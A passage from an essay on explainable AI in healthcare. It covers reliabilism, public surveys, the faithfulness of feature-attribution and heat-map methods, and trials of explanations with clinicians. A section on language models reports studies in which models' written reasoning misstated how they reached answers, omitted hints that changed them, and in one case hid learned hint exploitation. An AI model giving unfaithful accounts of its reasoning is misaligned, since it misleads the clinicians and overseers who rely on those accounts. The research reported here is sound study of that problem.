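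They call this position computational reliabilism and list four kinds of evidence for it. Developers can check the program against known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether its results depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. The program may have a history of successful use, and experts can judge it against what they know of medicine.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace such evidence. If doctors cannot trust a model because it is opaque, a second program that draws a heat map does not help, because it is opaque too. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanation but not to a scoring sheet, which a doctor can check by adding up the points. Their position on transparency is unclear. They say their theory does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque model is reliable.

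A deeper difficulty is that a process's reliability depends on which cases are counted. Hinton's AI surgeon is 90 per cent reliable across all patients, but in the example above it is 70 per cent reliable for the smaller group, and nobody knows how reliable it is for the rare tumour. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Testing alone cannot solve it, because somebody has to decide which patients count as similar, and that requires some idea of what makes the program succeed or fail.

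The theory has become more demanding since 2021. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) treat reliability as a matter of degree and want developers to report how stable it is when a system changes. They also warn that when a person and an AI system work together, a gain in overall accuracy can hide failures in particular groups.

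Even a doctor who is justified in believing a model's output may not know what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms to avoid unnecessary side effects. In their commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma would have a doctor assess each recommendation and discuss it with the patient, so their argument does not support an AI surgeon that decides by itself whom to operate on.

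### What reasons could add to a good record

An explanation might reveal that a model has stopped working because conditions have changed. The usual reply is that monitoring can reveal this too. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls for tests at other centres, separate results for subgroups and monitoring after a system enters use. It adds that regulators still approve models as fixed products, and that the rules for models that keep learning are incomplete.

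Monitoring works, but slowly. Suppose the AI surgeon's cure rate drops from 90 to 80 per cent. A hospital needs the results of about 70 operations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. By then the AI will have failed about seven patients whom it would previously have cured. If the drop affects only a group that makes up a fifth of the patients, the hospital will need about 350 operations. Since it can take years to establish that cancer has not returned, many more patients will have had surgery before the figures are complete. A faithful explanation could expose the problem with the first patient, if somebody recognised that the reason was wrong. Monitoring is far more practical where outcomes are known within hours, as with a sepsis warning.

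Another argument for requiring a model to give reasons is that patients cannot choose freely if they do not understand the recommendation. A program that ranks treatments by how long patients survive might override the preference of a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is offering only one option, and that the system should list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. This is largely convincing, since a patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy needs to know what each will be like. But the doctor must also know what the ranking measures. If the program learned from earlier doctors' choices, its ranking may reflect their view of which side effects are worth bearing, and a list of options would not reveal that.

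People also need to know the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. A bank could meet part of this need by showing a rejected applicant the data it used, correcting any errors and running the model again. That is less helpful when a score has as many inputs as COMPAS, because the person cannot tell which errors matter. Some people also object to the basis of the decision. A defendant may accept that 19-year-olds are arrested more often and still deny that a court should detain anyone for being 19. Evidence that the model is accurate does not address that objection, and the defendant cannot raise it without knowing that age affected the score.

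The argument from accuracy is weaker in courts than in medicine. In Hinton's example, the operation is meant to cure the patient, who benefits directly from a surgeon with a better record. A defendant may gain nothing from a more accurate prediction and is entitled to dispute its basis.

Finally, people can learn from errors if they know what caused them. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* notes that surgeons' accounts of their own actions are partly guesswork after the event, and that an AI surgeon's failures may be easier to study because the same system performs every operation. Investigators could compare those failures statistically and find, for instance, that most involved large tumours. This works for common errors, but they would have almost nothing to compare for an error that occurs once in 5,000 operations. Inspecting the model isn't guaranteed to help either. London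 gives the example of a model that associated a negative cocaine test with readmission to hospital, and knowing this doesn't show how to prevent readmissions.

### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Several of these replies offer a justification of the decision instead of an explanation of the model. In the sepsis case at the start, an explanation would show why the model gave a probability of 82 per cent, while a justification would show why the doctor should or should not start antibiotics. The justification could be based on the model's record with similar patients, the doctor's examination, the harm from each kind of mistake and the patient's wishes.

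Suppose the doctor thinks that leaving sepsis untreated is nine times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics. Treatment is the better choice whenever the probability *p* of sepsis satisfies 9*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 10 per cent. If the model's estimate of 82 per cent is well supported, the doctor can justify treatment to the patient and to a later inquiry without knowing how the model produced it.

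But this doctor knows about the steroid, which the model's prediction does not take into account. The real risk might be 5 per cent if the high prediction came almost entirely from the white-cell count, but close to 82 per cent if it came from falling blood pressure. The doctor cannot justify either decision without finding out something about the model. The doctor could, for example, enter a normal white-cell count and see how far the prediction drops, which doesn't require an explanation of the network's inner workings.

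Conversely, a decision can be fully explained and still be unjustified. This would have happened if a hospital had used the additive pneumonia model to send patients with asthma home.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that every output needs an explanation. A high-stakes decision always needs a justification, and accuracy can supply much of it when tests cover the right patients and use, and when results arrive soon enough to reveal a decline. Explanations of the model matter more when the person deciding has information that the model lacks, when similar cases are rare, or when somebody is entitled to challenge the grounds for the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, reaches the compatible conclusion that there is a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously,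 but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What members of the public prefer

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, selected to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing experts and deliberating. They weighed accuracy against explainability in AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and dealing with offenders. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system.

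| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The opaque system won 86 and 92 per cent of the votes in the two medical cases, but only 25 and 22 per cent in the other two. Jurors said that a rejected applicant could use an explanation to improve, and they worried more about biased data outside medicine. Still, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important to explain a kidney decision, although 33 chose the system that could not do so. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other cases spoke for people who would use the systems. This flaw may have made accuracy more vivid to jurors in the medical cases.

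*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When asked only how important it was for an AI system to be explainable, people gave average ratings of about 3.7 out of 5. The ratings stayed at that level or above whether the system was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. When people had to trade explainability against accuracy on a sliding scale, they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high.

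That lean was mild. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, even though the explainable end of the scale meant a system that was "not at all accurate" and therefore useless. Many people apparently wanted to keep some explainability even if the system became considerably less accurate.

A much larger survey seems to contradict the juries. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries in 2023. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2 per cent preferred an AI system with high accuracy and comprehensible decisions to one with higher accuracy and incomprehensible decisions. But the patients were not told how much higher, and both systems sounded good, whereas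 the jurors knew that their explainable system was worse than a human expert. Unlike the jurors, the patients had not spent five days on the subject. They were also a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general.

Other recent results also depend on the options researchers offer people. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6 per cent of the weight in their choices and accuracy 20.6 per cent. In such surveys, the weight of a feature depends partly on how widely its options differ, so a larger gap in accuracy could have reversed the order. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), participants preferred discussing an operation with a human doctor to discussing it with an AI system alone, even though the doctor gave them poorer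 information. A preference for Hinton's human surgeon could similarly come from a wish for human contact and have little to do with explanation.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash. They tested several assurances that might replace explanations, but not explanations themselves. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose an AI system that outperformed specialists than one that was worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic each added 11.1. Certification by the local hospital added only 7.8, although a local check is the one that could show whether the system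 works where the patient will be treated.

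## Whether explanations are true to the model

The jurors and patients who wanted an explanation presumably wanted a true one. Premise 4 of the argument for explainable AI is that engineers can supply one, either by building reasons into a model or by extracting them from a finished model. Building them in is easier to defend. When a doctor adds up the points on a scoring sheet, the explanation is the calculation itself, so it can't misdescribe how the doctor got the score. Extraction relies on a second program, and someone has to check whether that program describes the model correctly.

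### Faithful, plausible or useful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *The XAI alignment problem* (2023) takes this definition of plausibility from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) define causability as the extent to which an explanation gives a user a specified level of causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a particular context of use.

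An explanation of the sepsis warning could have any one of these qualities without the other two. Suppose falling blood pressure drove the network's prediction of 82 per cent. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody, and the doctor would learn nothing about the patient from it. An explanation that attributed the prediction to the white-cell count would be plausible, because infections raise the count, but it would be unfaithful and would give the doctor a false idea of the danger.

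Now suppose a separate program with access to the drug chart displays a note that the morning's steroid may be suppressing the man's fever. The doctor has just examined the man, who looks well, and doubts the note at first. After checking the chart, the doctor understands how the man could have sepsis without a fever. The note has causability, but it is not faithful, because the network that raised the alarm had no information about the steroid.

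To measure causability, Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements include "I could change the level of detail on demand" and "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". The score is the total divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1, and a user who is neutral on every statement gives 0.6. As an illustration, a doctor rated the Framingham risk tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease from factors such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

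The scale is quick to use, but it records only what users think of an explanation, without checking the explanation against the model or testing what users have understood. A doctor who believed the false story about the white-cell count could give it the top score for causal understanding. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) remarks that such scales prioritise brevity over validity. Causability has also been slow to spread. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, found only one recent article that based an explanation framework on causability, and that framework lacked a formal theory of causality.

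Engineers therefore cannot conclude from a high score for causability or plausibility that they have extracted a model's true reasons. They have to test whether the explanation is faithful to the model, and what to test depends on how the explanation was made.

### Four ways to explain a finished model

LIME, which imitates an opaque model with a simple model *g*, chooses the *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

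Σ π(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*) ]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the opaque model, *z* is an altered copy of the patient's record, and *z′* is the same copy in simplified, readable form. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Someone has to choose how fast the weight shrinks, and that choice can change the explanation completely.

Suppose the sepsis network gives a risk of 20 per cent at any heart rate up to 100, 60 per cent at 120 and zero at 150, with straight lines in between. The patient's heart rate is 110. The best-fitting line for copies with heart rates of 100, 110 and 120 climbs by two percentage points per beat, so heart rate seems very important. The best-fitting line for nine equally weighted copies, spaced ten beats apart from 70 to 150, is flat, so heart rate seems not to matter.

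Shapley values come from a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to explain predictions, in a method called SHAP. The value for feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ { |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! } × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *p* is the number of features, the sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the size of the group. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* have the patient's values and the others have values from a baseline, such as a typical patient. The factorials ensure that every order of adding the features counts equally.

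For a risk score with two features, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose the model gives these risks:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 5% | 15% |
| Low blood pressure | 25% | 65% |

The patient has both signs, and the baseline is a patient with neither. Both fractions in the formula equal one half. Fever adds 10 points if it comes first (from 5 to 15) and 40 if it comes second (from 25 to 65), so its Shapley value is 25. Low blood pressure adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 35. The two values add up to 60, the difference between the patient's risk of 65 per cent and the baseline of 5 per cent.

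A doctor might take this to mean that the patient's risk would be 25 points lower without the fever. According to the table, it would be 40 points lower. The Shapley value correctly divides the 60 points by a consistent rule, but it doesn't measure how much the risk would fall without the fever. It also depends on the baseline. If the comparison is with a ward where half the patients have a fever and half, independently, have low blood pressure, the values drop to 16.25 and 21.25. With 20 features there are more than a million groups to consider, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

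Saliency maps, or heat maps, colour an image according to how much each part influenced the output. The simplest use the input gradient, which describes only the effect of tiny changes and so can miss decisive evidence. If a network's output rises from 0 to 100 per cent as a patch brightens from black to half brightness, then stays at 100, the gradient at full brightness is zero, although blacking out the patch would reverse the diagnosis. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image, and would attribute the full 100 percentage points to the patch. Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarser.

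A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the fever, there would have been no warning". Holzinger imagines a pathologist asking what would happen if the cells in a tissue sample were slightly bigger. A program can confirm the answer by running the model on the changed input, so a counterfactual is true of the model, though it may be far from complete. If the hospital's alarm sounds above 30 per cent, removing either the fever or the low blood pressure from the example in the table would silence it. A doctor who sees only one of these counterfactuals might think the other sign was unimportant. A change that silences the alarm also may not cure the patient, whose infection would remain if a drug brought down the fever.

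### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

An obvious way to test a heat map is to ruin the network and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with several networks, including Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output and continuing until none were left.

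The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the researchers scrambled the network. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while tracing the output back to the pixels, stayed the same no matter how much of it they scrambled. So did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. When the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the first layers were random, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

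The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A heat map that follows the border of a lung could therefore reassure a doctor while containing no information about how the network reached its output.

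*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) exposed a weakness in the test by changing the task. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network may respond most strongly to it, because there is nothing else to respond to. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. The method can therefore sometimes reflect what a network has learned. But a doctor looking at a single X-ray cannot tell whether the method works in that case, and passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it describes the network correctly.

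### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers more often check whether a heat map highlights the diseased area. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues published a careful test of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, using three network designs from 2015 and 2016. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, from fluid around the lungs to pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts agree.

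Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its maps overlapped with the first radiologists' outlines 24 per cent less, on average, than the second group's outlines did. It was also 29 per cent worse when judged by whether the hottest point on the map lay inside the outline. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76 per cent lower, and generally struggled with findings that were small or had complicated shapes. On two of the ten findings, its overlap was better than the second group's.

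The networks identified pacemakers, tubes and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the heatmap fell on the device in only about 36 per cent of cases. Heatmaps have a similar problem in breast imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on the same kind of pointing test. Five of the 14 studies checked only whether the explanations looked sensible.

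These results are worrying for anyone who uses a heat map to find a lesion, but they don't settle whether the maps are faithful to the network. If a map misses the lesion, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily tell which. If a network had learned to detect a hospital's printed marker, a faithful map would highlight the marker and score zero. Agreement with radiologists measures plausibility, so a developer who chose the method with the best score might be choosing the one that best hides the network's shortcuts.

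### Methods that contradict one another

If several methods explain the same prediction differently, a user has to decide which to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often encountered this problem. One recalled a loan refusal in which the applicant's bankruptcy was a reason to refuse according to one method and a reason to lend according to another.

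The researchers compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news text and photographs. One of their measures is the share of the most important features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

For text, *k* was 11 words. A stricter version of the measure, which counts a word only if it has the same rank in both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both used patches of the image as features, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and a related method called SmoothGrad, which rate single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

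Agreement scores were higher on data about criminal defendants, partly because the data had only seven features and the researchers compared each method's top five. Any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, and random lists would share 3.6 on average, which gives a score of 0.71. Other measures on the same data showed less agreement. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants. The models were simple, such as small neural networks and collections of decision trees, and disagreement tended to increase with the complexity of the model and the number of features.

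Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. In the two-feature risk score, the fever has a Shapley value of 25 points, while removing it changes the score by 40, and both figures are correct. But users seldom know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would settle the conflict. In 86 per cent of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know.

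*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would make explanations less confusing for users, and it may produce models that are easier to explain. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so their explanations still need to be tested against the model.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what anyone can infer from Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. They considered methods that are complete and linear, two properties that the methods' designers advertise as virtues. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline, as 25 and 35 added up to 60. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each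 feature, the value the method gives each feature depends only on that feature's function.

The user in the theorem wants to know how the model behaves close to a particular patient, for instance whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the predicted risk. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
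- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and that consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the question from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both terms refer to the worst case among the models in question. If a rule is guaranteed an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the risk would fall, it can guarantee at most a 20 per cent chance of being right when the risk would rise. Someone who ignored the explanation and guessed could do as well.

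The reason is easiest to see when temperature is the only feature. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average. Two models that both give a risk of 40 per cent at 38°C and an average of 10 per cent across the ward will both have an attribution of 30 points, even if the risk rises above 38°C in one and falls in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity remains with many features. By changing how a model behaves far from the patient, they could give it any attribution they liked while leaving its behaviour near the patient unchanged.

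Shapley values can still be reliable under the theorem, as they are for a linear model, and training might seldom produce the awkward networks in the proof. The researchers therefore also trained ten small networks on each of five tables and three sets of images. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

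Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first, then testing it directly by changing the input and running the model again. The sepsis doctor would do this by entering a normal white-cell count. A question about one number takes a few runs, but the number of runs grows quickly for questions about many features at once. The researchers estimate that an engineer would need roughly 20,000 runs to find out reliably whether small changes to ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, could shift the output by more than 1 per cent, even for a model whose output cannot change abruptly. A computer can do that before a hospital buys the system, but a doctor cannot specify and interpret such a test for every patient.

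### False hope for the single patient

Failures like these led Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) to argue, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, that present methods are unlikely to give doctors trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. One of their examples, quoted in *Uncovering the black box*, is a heat map for a diagnosis of pneumonia that covers much of one quadrant of a lung. The clinician can't tell whether the network responded to a cloudy patch of lung, the shape of the heart's border or a texture left by the X-ray machine.

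This objection would hold even if the heat map were perfectly faithful. The map shows where the network found its evidence, but the doctor has to infer what that evidence was. Doctors who already suspect pneumonia will naturally assume that the network relied on the same signs they see. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published the same year, warned regulators about the same methods. Many approved medical devices use opaque models, so a rule requiring explanations from every device would in practice require post-hoc explanations.

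Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the example depends on the data being an image. If an explanation of a prediction from a patient's record singles out body-mass index and blood glucose, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether they are plausible reasons. This answers the complaint about vague locations, but it does not make the explanation faithful to the model. The experiments in which SHAP did little better than guessing used tables of data, so they are relevant to measurements like glucose too.

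A stronger argument for explanations is that they can show developers that a model is clinically implausible before anyone tests it on patients in a slow and expensive trial. In the best-known case, from 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly when the X-rays came from the same collections as the training data. The networks did much worse on patients from other hospitals. The training images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources, and heat maps often highlighted the edges of the images and the letters that staff use to mark the left or right side. When the researchers swapped these markers between X-rays, the networks' predictions changed.

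DeGrave and his co-authors pointed out that tests at other hospitals can miss such a shortcut, because it may work there too. Heat maps helped here for reasons that seldom apply to a doctor with one patient. A letter outside the body cannot be a sign of pneumonia, so its location was enough to raise suspicion. The researchers could also look for a pattern across many images. Most importantly, they treated each map as a clue and checked it by altering the image, so a misleading map would have wasted some of their time but harmed no patients.

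Ghassemi's position is close to this. According to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article on one of her talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws and biases. The two sides disagree mainly about using explanations at the bedside. The critics have the stronger case there when the model reads images. When it uses tables of patient data, a doctor can often get a more dependable answer by changing an entry and rerunning the model than by reading an attribution. Developers cannot treat clean heat maps as proof that a model has no shortcuts, because the method may miss a shortcut or the shortcut may lie inside the lung.

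Premise 4 thus holds where the reasons are built into a model that people can follow, but not as a general claim about extraction. This weakens the case for keeping an opaque network and running LIME or SHAP beside it. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* argues further that, despite years of research, post-hoc tools have had little effect on the work of developers, experts and decision-makers, and that the field should agree on what an explanation is before inventing more tools.

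### Reasons in a language model's own words

A doctor can ask a large language model for its reasons and get an answer in clear sentences, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are usually plausible, but a model generates them in the same way as any other text, by producing likely words, and nothing in that process ensures that they match the calculation behind the answer.

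In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the calculation it performed. They traced the calculations inside the company's 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which it had not used.

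Few hospitals can trace a model's internal calculations. A simpler test is to plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Among cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, both models from early 2025. In another experiment, the team trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the task sets its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

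In medicine, the hint could be a diagnosis suggested in a referral letter. A model might adopt that diagnosis and then write a textbook argument for it from the patient's symptoms. A doctor reading the argument would think that two independent assessments had reached the same conclusion, when the model had taken its diagnosis from the letter.

In 2025, Katie Matton and colleagues tested whether models from 2022 to 2024 accurately explained their answers to medical questions. They changed one fact in a question at a time, measured how much each change affected the answers, and compared the results with the facts presented as important in the explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which clinical evidence had influenced the answer. On questions about social situations, some explanations hid the influence of a stereotype.

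A model's explanation can misstate its reasons even when no hint has been planted. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether A is bigger than B and whether B is bigger than A, and looked for cases where a model consistently gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. In their 2025 study, this happened with 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low figure is encouraging, but the test detects only reasons that lead to a contradiction. In Chen and colleagues' test, the same Claude model failed to mention most of the hints that had changed its answers.

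A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test with hints that took several steps to decode. The models had to work through the hints in writing to use them, and their reasoning almost always showed that they had done so. A doctor might therefore put more trust in a long drug-dose calculation, where each line depends on the one before, than in three sentences justifying a diagnosis the model could have reached without writing anything.

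That safeguard is weakening. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Matton and colleagues' method doesn't depend on what a model writes about itself. A hospital can delete the suggested diagnosis from a set of referral letters, run the model again and count how often its answer changes. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the hospital would also have to rerun the unaltered letters to see how many answers change anyway.

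## Whether explanations help people decide better

Premise 5 of the argument for explainable AI is that people decide better when they receive a model's reasons. Even a faithful explanation does not guarantee this, because the reader may misunderstand it, ignore it or already know what it contains. Suppose a hospital introduces sepsis warnings with explanations, and its doctors become more accurate. The warnings alone might have had the same effect. To measure what the explanations added, the hospital would have to give other doctors the same warnings without explanations and compare the two groups. Many studies compare explained advice only with no advice, so they cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

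### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made both comparisons by pooling the results of 33 experiments. Explained advice beat no advice by 0.52, but it beat unexplained advice by only 0.09. These figures are standardised differences:

(average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

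If scores in an experiment have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an advantage of 0.52 standard deviations is 5.2 points and an advantage of 0.09 is 0.9 points. With the smaller advantage, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations made no difference.

Even 0.09 is probably too high. The advantage was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.14. The low-risk experiments are therefore consistent with no benefit or a small one, but they rule out a large benefit on average. A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

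The kind of explanation did not make a significant difference either. The advantage was 0.11 for methods such as SHAP that rate the importance of features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Most of the variation between experiments came from five of the 68 comparisons, and the average without them was 0.10. Few experiments used interpretable models, so the pooled figures mainly describe post-hoc explanations.

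### Heat maps that exposed a bias

Explanations might help doctors notice when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help from a model, they were right about 73 per cent of the time.

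Participants then received predictions for six more patients, some from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

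The heat maps contained clues to the bias. One model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. But a clinician had to infer from a coloured patch over a bone that the model was responding to age, and had only a few patients in which to spot the pattern.

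### The same clinicians with and without explanations

In three smaller studies, clinicians worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The model explained its estimates by pointing to similar parts of images from its training data. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight doctors chose insulin doses for 40 patients, and the researchers compared these with the doses three specialists recommended. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes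 the third, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with heat maps as the explanation.

| Task and measure | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Insulin dose, average error in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In all three, the explanations brought a further improvement, but it was too small to be statistically significant. A study with eight or ten participants can easily miss a modest benefit. But the explanations always came last, so practice could have produced some of the apparent gain.

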